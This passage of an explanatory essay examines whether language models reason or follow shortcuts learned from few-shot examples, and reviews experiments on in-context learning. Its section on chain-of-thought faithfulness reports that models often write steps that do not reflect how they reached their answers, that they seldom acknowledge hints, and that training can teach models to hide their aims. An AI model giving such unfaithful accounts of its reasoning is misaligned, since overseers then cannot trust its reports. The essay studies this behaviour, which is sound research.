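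Repetition could strengthen the effect. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (ICLR 2024), Yan, Xu and colleagues found that the more often two tokens occur together in a prompt, the more strongly a model connects them. This can help, as when repeated examples lead a model to answer in minutes. But if both examples had taken 7 minutes, repetition would also have strengthened the coincidental link between "Time:" and 7. The same process may contribute to the errors models make after a series of examples whose answers are all A.

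A function vector that restores accuracy on ordinary queries could encode either rule, because both rules give 7 and 8 on the examples. It might make the later layers repeat the time, or make them work out how many toys each machine has to make, then multiply. So Yin and Steinhardt's finding that few-shot accuracy depends little on induction heads doesn't show that models avoid shortcuts.

### Small transformers that learn linear functions

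It is hard to tell what a large language model had already learned before it received the few-shot examples, so some researchers train small transformers from scratch on artificial tasks, where they control all the training data.

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg, Tsipras and colleagues trained transformers to infer linear functions from examples. A linear function multiplies each input number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the examples are (1, 0) → 3 and (0, 1) → 2, the weights must be 3 and 2, so the answer for (4, 5) is 3 × 4 + 2 × 5 = 22. A model that copied the answer of the nearest example would give 2.

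Their functions had 20 inputs, and each prompt used new random weights. After training, a transformer with 9.5 million parameters did nearly as well as least squares, the standard method for finding such weights. It could not have relied on weights it remembered from training. Choosing the best of the 32 million sets it had seen would have given an error of about 0.2, while its actual error after 40 examples was 0.0006. (Always answering zero gives an error of 1.)

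They also changed the prompts in ways that don't affect least squares, which has no error after 40 examples in any row of the table.

| Prompt with 40 examples | Transformer's error |
|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 0.0006 |
| Query inputs mostly differ in sign pattern from the examples | 0.004 |
| All inputs half as large | 0.013 |
| All inputs twice as large | 0.043 |
| All inputs a third as large | 0.30 |
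| All inputs three times as large | 0.58 |

The second row is good evidence against copying, because the query was usually far from every example and a nearest-neighbor method did much worse. The last two rows show that the transformer had learned something that closely matches least squares, but only for numbers of about the size it saw in training.

Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, moved the center of the inputs from 0 to 2 or 4. The transformers' accuracy declined gradually at 2, but at 4 they no longer learned from the examples. Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026), in *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to sort points into two groups. When the groups differed only in how widely their points were spread, the model got 83.0% right, close to the best possible rule's 84.0%. Its outputs were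 not much like an average over similar examples. Their evidence about the steps inside the network is weaker because they observed those steps without changing any of them.

### Training with a shortcut in the examples

Linear functions offer no shortcut that a model could learn instead of the intended rule. In *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) used a task that does, which was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photos where the background matched the bird in 90% of the examples. They converted each photo into a vector with an existing image network, then trained a transformer on sequences of up to 512 labeled photos. Their main measure was accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

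At first, the transformer scored 87% with 4 examples and 85% with 512, so it had evidently stored the task in its weights instead of using the examples. To prevent this, the researchers shuffled the numbers in the photo vectors, using a new order for every sequence. The model then had to learn from the examples, and its score rose from 71% with 4 examples to 93% with 512.

The image network represented birds much more clearly than backgrounds, which made the shortcut easy to avoid. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore made a harder version by adding a strong background signal to each photo's vector. They also changed the training queries so that the background no longer helped with them, though it still usually matched the bird in the examples. When they trained the model on these queries, its score on the harder version rose from 77% to 90%.

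This training seemed to teach the model to ignore one particular background signal, not to detect shortcuts in general. A model trained this way on the original photos scored 100% on the hard version when the background matched the bird and 0% when it didn't. When the task was to identify the background in the original photos, with the bird as the misleading cue, the model scored 9% on the worst combination of bird and background.

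They then trained on many tasks made from other nature photos, each with its own planted shortcut. With 256 examples, the best model scored 92% on the original bird photos without having trained on them, but only 2% on the hard version, where a conventional method designed to resist such shortcuts scored 79%. Training on varied shortcuts therefore helped with a new task only when the shortcut wasn't too strong. These models had about 80 million parameters and never learned any language, so the results don't show how a large language model would respond to the same training.

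### Forcing a model to infer the task

Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024), in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, tried to block shortcuts through the network's design. A shortcut here means predicting an answer by comparing the query directly with the examples, rather than inferring the task variable (the hidden quantity that defines the task) and then applying it. In the linear example above, the task variable is the pair of weights 3 and 2.

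One study compared an ordinary transformer with one split into two parts. One part compressed the examples into a short summary, and the other answered the query using only that summary, so the summary had to contain everything the second part needed to know about the task. The tasks included linear and more complex functions, visual puzzles from intelligence tests, and data on the effects of switching off genes.

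The split made little difference. Both designs did well on familiar kinds of queries, and fairly well on classification tasks and new combinations of familiar puzzle rules. Both did much worse on numerical prediction tasks when the inputs were spread three times as widely as in training, and the split design did slightly worse there than the ordinary one.

To find the cause, Mittal and colleagues tried to read the true task variable from the summary, and in most tasks they could do so quite accurately. Training the network to include the variable more explicitly barely helped. But when they replaced the second part with the correct calculation, such as multiplying by the weights and adding, the model solved most of the tasks even on unfamiliar queries. So the model had usually inferred the right task variable but had not learned to apply it properly.

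The result shows that a wrong answer to an altered query doesn't prove that a model inferred the wrong rule. However, the network was trained only on a narrow range of numbers, so its failure to learn multiplication in general isn't surprising, and a large language model has seen far more arithmetic.

### Looking for a formula inside a large model

In the earlier altered query about when algae covered a quarter of a pond, the right answer is day 28, but the shortcut of subtracting one day gives day 29.

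If the model answers 29, a researcher could use a function vector to test whether the examples caused this. They would extract the vector from the examples, then add it while the model processes the altered query without examples. This should make 29 more likely if the vector carries "subtract one", or 28 if it carries the intended rule. A vector of the same size from an unrelated task would serve as a control.

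Another test would show whether the model uses the word "quarter". The researcher would run the model on two queries that differ only in "half" and "quarter", then copy the vectors for "quarter" into the run with "half". A model that calculates from the fraction should change its answer from 29 to 28, while one that always subtracts a day should still answer 29. Finding information about "quarter" in the network would not show that the model uses it, because Mittal and colleagues' models contained the right information but failed to use it.

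None of the experiments described here included such a test on altered queries in a large language model. Opiełka and colleagues came closest when they used a vector to switch a model from giving translations to giving opposites. But each of their examples fitted only one of the two relations, so they did not test a shortcut that fits every example.

These tests might also reveal a method other than the shortcut or the textbook one. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the total at roughly 92. Another finds only the last digit, using something like a memorized table in which 6 and 9 give 5. Combining the two gives 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the one.

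Neither the table nor the estimate could produce 95 alone. Together they work for other sums too, as long as the estimate is close enough, so differing from the school method does not by itself make this a shortcut. A researcher who looked only for carrying, or only for a stored answer to 36 + 59, would have missed this method.

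## What passing or failing such a test shows about reasoning

Researchers who know the same experiments still disagree about what few-shot examples do. Some think the examples only give a model a pattern to continue. Others think the examples call up abilities the model already has, or can teach it a rule that it then applies to new cases.

### Three views of what examples do

The best-known version of the first view dates from 2021, when Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots". *CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) similarly argues that the steps in a model's worked solutions imitate reasoning from its training data or prompt, and that they help because text of this form often happens to end in the right answer. The planted cues are the best evidence for this view. A model that can judge film reviews but mislabels one because it ends in "movie" is continuing a pattern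 instead of doing the task.

Success with new material is harder to explain this way. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2025) describes models that read one definition of an invented phrase, "winking at pringles" (indulging in frivolity), and then interpreted it correctly in new sentences. If using a definition also counts as continuing a pattern, as a defender could reply, then "pattern" covers anything a model could do, and the view no longer predicts which altered queries a model will fail.

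Bonial and colleagues think that examples call up what a model learned in training. Given 1 + 3 = 5 and 7 + 12 = 20, a Llama 3 model without instruction training answers 12 to 8 + 3. The examples presumably direct it to add the numbers and then add one, both of which it already knew how to do. This view fits well with earlier experiments in which random labels and invalid worked steps did surprisingly little harm. It also fits a set of 1,000 experiments that Bonial and colleagues cite, in which models without instruction training needed examples to do the tasks, while models with it could do many of the same tasks without any.

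They also distinguish understanding something from applying it. A student who understands verbs can explain what a verb is and recognize one. A linguist who works out the parts of speech in an unfamiliar language applies that understanding. In their view, models have the understanding but don't apply it, partly because the person who writes the examples has already done the generalizing. That argument seems too broad, because a teacher who chooses good examples has also done the generalizing, and the student still deserves credit for solving the next problem.

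Some of their evidence is also dated. On a test of recognizing social blunders, the best model scored 0.4 and children aged 9 to 11 averaged 0.82, but that model, a version of Flan-T5, is far weaker than current models. They do accept that it would count against their view if a model still applied its knowledge when the experimenter had ruled out help from training. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-2 is fairly close to such a result, though the model may have practiced on similar puzzles.

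The best case for the view that examples can teach a rule comes from Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama3-70B puzzles like this one:

> lamp river lamp. spoon cloud spoon. tiger bread

If a puzzle begins with "tiger" and "bread" and follows the pattern ABA, the next word is "tiger". Other puzzles followed the pattern ABB, which would make the next word "bread". The words were random, and the examples shared none of them, so associations between particular words could not help. With two examples, the model got 95% right.

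Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that seem to do this. Early heads mark each word with its role, A or B. Later heads predict which role comes next, and the last group finds the word with that role. To test this, they compared sequences such as "lamp river lamp" and "river lamp lamp". Both end in "lamp", but it is an A in the first and a B in the second. When they copied the outputs of the relevant heads from one prompt into the other, the model's answer moved toward the one the other rule would give. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports that transformers trained from scratch on a similar task also develop heads that mark each word's role.

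Passing this test is good evidence that a model can take a rule from examples and use it on new words. The rule is very simple, though, and the training data probably contained many ABA sequences. *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (2024) makes the more general objection that even if a task is new to a model, its training data may have included similar ones.

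A model can also learn the wrong rule from examples. It might learn "subtract and halve" from solved bat-and-ball problems, just as Llama3-70B learned ABA. So a model that fails an altered query may still have learned a rule.

### Four replies to a failure

The invented model P from earlier got 80 of 100 altered queries right without examples but only 50 with them, while its shortcut answers rose from 4 to 38. There are at least four objections to concluding from this that P doesn't reason, and each leads to a prediction that an experimenter could check.

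| Reply | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| People also persist with a practiced formula. | People who see the same examples give the shortcut answer about as often, and recover about as quickly after a counterexample. |
| P took the examples as a sign of what the user wanted. | Shortcut answers nearly disappear when the prompt warns that the last question may need a different method. A general instruction to be careful does much less. |
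| P has the ability but didn't use it. | P solves the altered queries without examples. With the examples still in the prompt, room to write out its steps restores its accuracy. |
| The examples merely distracted P. | Unrelated examples of the same length lower accuracy just as much, and the wrong answers are scattered. |

#### People make such mistakes too

People persist with practiced formulas, as Luchins's students did with the water jars. They also make the kinds of mistakes that critics fault models for. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) compared people with 46 models on short everyday scenarios. In one, the coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. People were right 79% of the time. When stew replaced the coffee, fewer than 1% were right. Models tended to do badly on the same items as people.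 People who saw an item twice often made the same mistake again, so inattention can't explain all of these errors.

Studdiford and Lupyan argue that if sensitivity to irrelevant details shows that models don't really reason, then people don't either. This is a fair objection to using the working definition of reasoning to judge a whole person or model, but the definition still makes sense for single answers. Someone who says the stew gets warmer has not derived that from the conditions in the problem, though the same person can reconsider and see the mistake. Human errors are therefore a good reason not to conclude that P can't reason, but they don't make P's shortcut answers reasoning.

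The study did not test the effect of solved examples. Its most accurate models were less like people. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, compared with 71% for people.

A comparison with people also has to be fair. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a study in which people did better than language models on the grammar of deeply nested sentences. The people, unlike the models, had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher gave the models a few examples, they did as well as people or better. To test whether people and P persist with a formula to the same extent, an experimenter would have to give both the same examples and about the same instructions.

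#### What the user wants

Perhaps P inferred from ten bat-and-ball problems that the user wanted the same method again. Following the examples is often sensible. Someone who writes 1 + 3 = 5 and 7 + 12 = 20 presumably wants 12 for 8 + 3, even though the ordinary answer is 11.

Sometimes a model has only the examples to go on, and they fit more than one rule. If a b c becomes a b d, then i j k could become i j l, by moving the last letter one place along the alphabet, or i j d, by replacing the last letter with d. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, found that 46% of GPT-4's errors on letter puzzles followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in an earlier study. Calling such errors failures of reasoning would be harsh. The same is true of errors on the reviews whose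 labels could refer to either sentiment or topic.

The reply is much weaker when the query alone determines the answer. If a coat and a hat cost $200 together and the hat costs $40, the coat costs $160. Hardly any user would want the answer $80 just because the earlier problems involved halving. If the user mistyped and meant a difference of $40, a helpful model would point out the possible mistake.

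Warning the model that the last question may be different would help to test this reply, but it might also just make the model read more carefully. The experiment therefore needs a second, general instruction for comparison. In the study of semantic illusions, such an instruction helped GPT-3 a great deal, although misunderstanding what the user wanted is not a plausible explanation for its earlier errors.

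#### An unused ability

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence from performance, following Chomsky's 1965 work on language. Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behavior meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and one who knows the material can panic and perform badly. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers often use this distinction to dismiss a model's successes but rarely to excuse its failures.

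The letter puzzles show why it can be right to excuse a failure. Critics had found that GPT-4 did much worse when the puzzles used a scrambled alphabet. In the example that Webb and colleagues print, w comes after k and j comes after n, so if x y l k becomes x y l w, then f z t n should become f z t j. Webb's group suspected that GPT-4 could handle the analogy but had trouble counting positions in the alphabet. When GPT-4 could run code, it used the code to find the positions and did about as well as people.

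GPT-4 could solve many more of these puzzles than its first scores suggested, but the explanation that it simply couldn't follow the order of the letters may be wrong. Without the code, the prompt told GPT-4 to give only the answer, whereas with the code it usually wrote out its steps as well, so the steps may have caused some of the improvement. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) also reports that GPT models were generally good at naming the letter before or after a given one in a scrambled alphabet, which makes that explanation less likely.

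P solved 80 of the altered queries without examples, so it had an ability that the examples stopped it from using. If ten solved problems can do that, the ability is at least not very robust. The reply goes wrong when it excuses every failure, because if each right answer counts as competence and each wrong one as a lapse in performance, no result could count against a model. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that many cognitive scientists doubt there is an absolute gap between competence and performance even in people.

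Another way to look for an unused ability is to check the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests treating the probabilities a model assigns to text as its competence, and its responses to prompts as its performance. Suppose P answers day 29 to the problem about algae covering a quarter of a pond, but gives the correct answer, day 28, almost the same probability. This would be weak evidence that P can solve the problem, since 28 might be likely just because it is close to 29.

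#### Distraction

Distraction might explain the scattered mistakes of the invented model Q, but it doesn't explain why most of P's mistakes were the shortcut answer.

Millière and Rathkopf describe a subtler possibility, in which one process inside a network interferes with another. Small networks can learn a general method for clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 is 2 on a 12-hour clock, while memorized answers still interfere with their results for a time. Something similar could happen in P if the examples strengthened a formula that competed with a sound method. This would be more than distraction, because P would have learned a shortcut from the examples even though it also had a sound method.

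### Passing with another stored pattern

Passing the test is also ambiguous evidence of reasoning. Suppose a model has seen ten solved bat-and-ball problems and still answers $160 to the question about the coat and the hat. It has not applied the formula blindly, but it may have switched to another familiar pattern, since subtracting one price from a total is among the most common exercises in school arithmetic.

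To switch patterns correctly, the model had to treat $40 as a price and not a difference, despite ten examples that suggested otherwise. By the working definition, this counts as reasoning, because the answer changed correctly when a relevant condition changed. But it doesn't show what the model would do if it had no suitable pattern to switch to.

Comparing common alterations with unusual ones, as suggested for the ARC puzzles, would help show how much a model relies on familiarity. Bonial and colleagues cite evidence that familiarity matters even in simpler tasks, such as completing repeated sequences of random tokens, which models do less well when the tokens were rare in training. They recommend replacing familiar scenarios with unusual ones and making small edits that reverse the answer but keep most of the wording. They also recommend trying several wordings of each prompt and reporting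 how much the results vary. One correct answer about the coat's price shows little if the model gets it wrong in four other wordings.

### When written steps count as evidence

A correct answer is hard to interpret partly because the model's written steps may not show how it got there. For the earlier problem about a jacket and a scarf that cost $190 together, where the jacket costs $40 more than two scarves, a model might write x + (2x + 40) = 190, then 3x = 150, then x = 50. These steps look like reasoning, but the models that picked option (A) because of earlier answers also wrote plausible arguments.

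*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives four criteria for a faithful chain of thought, one that correctly describes what led to the answer. The last column of the table applies them to the scarf problem.

| Criterion | What it requires | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Each step makes a difference to the conclusion. | Change 3x = 150 to 3x = 120 and let the model continue. The answer should become $40. |
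| Causal dependence | The conclusion really comes from the steps. | Add a false hint that the scarf costs $75. The answer should not switch to $75 while the steps ignore the hint. |
| Completeness | The steps include every important cause of the answer. | Remove the solved examples. If the answer changes, the steps should have mentioned their influence. |
| Soundness | The steps are correct reasoning. | Check the algebra. |

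Models often fail such checks. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, the prompt contained a hint about the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Other models made a mistake in their steps and then used the right value without acknowledging the correction. For example, a model might calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value, 13, when adding up the sides. The correct final answer can't have come from the steps as written.

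Barez and colleagues call soundness and the other three criteria jointly necessary, but they also concede that a model can reason badly and report it faithfully. Such a report would be ideal for detecting shortcuts. If a model writes (190 − 40) / 2 = 75 and its answer depends on that line, the line shows exactly how it got the answer. Showing that a model reasons well requires all four criteria, because sound algebra proves little if the answer came from somewhere else.

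These tests also have problems. If an experimenter changes one line to 3x = 120, the model may react to the line being unlike anything it would write. The model may also have reached its answer by two routes at once. In one case, researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a solution, and the model still gave 12 as the square root of 144. This shows that the model didn't need the step, but not whether the step contributed to the original answer. Some researchers also think that tests with hints exaggerate how unfaithful models are.

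A model's written steps may be more trustworthy on hard problems. If a model can solve a problem only when it writes out its work, the writing must help somehow, but it might help by providing extra computation rather than through the reasoning it appears to contain. In one study, models with suitable training solved more problems when they produced meaningless filler such as rows of dots, although Shakespeare's sonnets had the opposite effect in the grid-puzzle experiment described earlier. So even when written steps improve results, researchers still need to check whether changing the steps changes the answer.

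People also give plausible but false reasons for their choices, as Nisbett and Wilson found in the 1970s. Barez and colleagues still think models should meet a higher standard, partly because researchers can inspect a model's internal workings and because training can teach a model to hide its real aims. But a person or a model may reason well and describe that reasoning badly. The written steps in an unfaithful chain of thought therefore can't be used to show that a model reasoned, but their unfaithfulness isn't evidence that it didn't.

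### Can a formula be reasoning?

Suppose three students have seen solved bat-and-ball problems. Ana sets up the equation x + (x + D) = T each time, where T is the total price and D is the price difference, and derives x = (T − D) / 2. Ben has memorized the formula and knows that it applies only when there is one of each item and the problem gives the difference between their prices. Carl has memorized only the formula and uses it for every problem. If two items cost $13 together and their prices differ by $10, all three students say the cheaper one costs $1.50.

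The question about the coat and the hat separates Carl from the others. He says the coat costs $80. Ben sees that the $40 is not a difference, so he subtracts it from $200 and gets $160, as Ana does. An altered query of this kind therefore can't distinguish Ana from Ben.

It isn't obvious that it should. Ben checks whether his formula applies and then uses it correctly, which is a good deduction. Many people who could not derive the quadratic formula use it sensibly. And once Ana has derived (T − D) / 2 a few times, she will probably remember it and do what Ben does.

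Ben meets one part of Bonial and colleagues' definition of applying knowledge, which is carrying out a procedure in a given situation. He may not meet the other part, which is using what one has learned to solve a new kind of problem. Millière and Rathkopf would judge him by how general his method is, not by how closely it resembles Ana's. They say that a system with a table of memorized sums would not be competent at addition, but that one with a general algorithm would be, even if no human adds that way. Ben's formula falls between the two, because it works for any prices but only for one type of problem.

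An experimenter can tell Ana from Ben only with a problem for which Ben has no formula, such as the jacket that costs $40 more than two scarves. Ana writes a new equation and gets $50. Carl says $75. Ben can tell that his formula doesn't apply, but he has no other, so he has to guess or give up. A model's wrong answers are therefore worth recording even when it avoids the shortcut.

Ben might have memorized a formula for that problem too, which would be (T − D) / 3. The way to make this less plausible is to vary several conditions at once. Suppose a jackets and b scarves cost T together, and each jacket costs D more than c scarves. If a scarf costs x, then:

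a(cx + D) + bx = T

x = (T − aD) / (ac + b)

For example, if two jackets and three scarves cost $290, and a jacket costs $40 more than two scarves, a scarf costs (290 − 80) / 7 = $30. The original bat-and-ball problem is the case where a, b and c are all 1. If each can be any whole number from 1 to 9, there are 729 combinations, which need 441 different formulas in terms of T and D.

An experimenter could use only the original case in the examples and draw the queries from all 729 combinations. A model like Carl would keep answering (T − D) / 2. A model like Ben would do well on the few combinations that are common in textbooks and badly on the rest. A model like Ana would make more mistakes as the arithmetic got harder, but would otherwise do about equally well on every combination.

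Ben could still pass by memorizing the general formula. But he would then have to work out from each story which numbers are a, b and c, and that is most of what Ana does when she sets up her equation. No finite set of queries can rule out a large enough store of formulas, just as no finite set of examples can rule out every unintended rule. If a model passed all 729, only the steps between the question and the answer could show whether it works like Ana or like Ben. A researcher could look for those steps inside the model, for instance by testing whether it works out the price of c scarves along the way and whether changing that number changes the answer.
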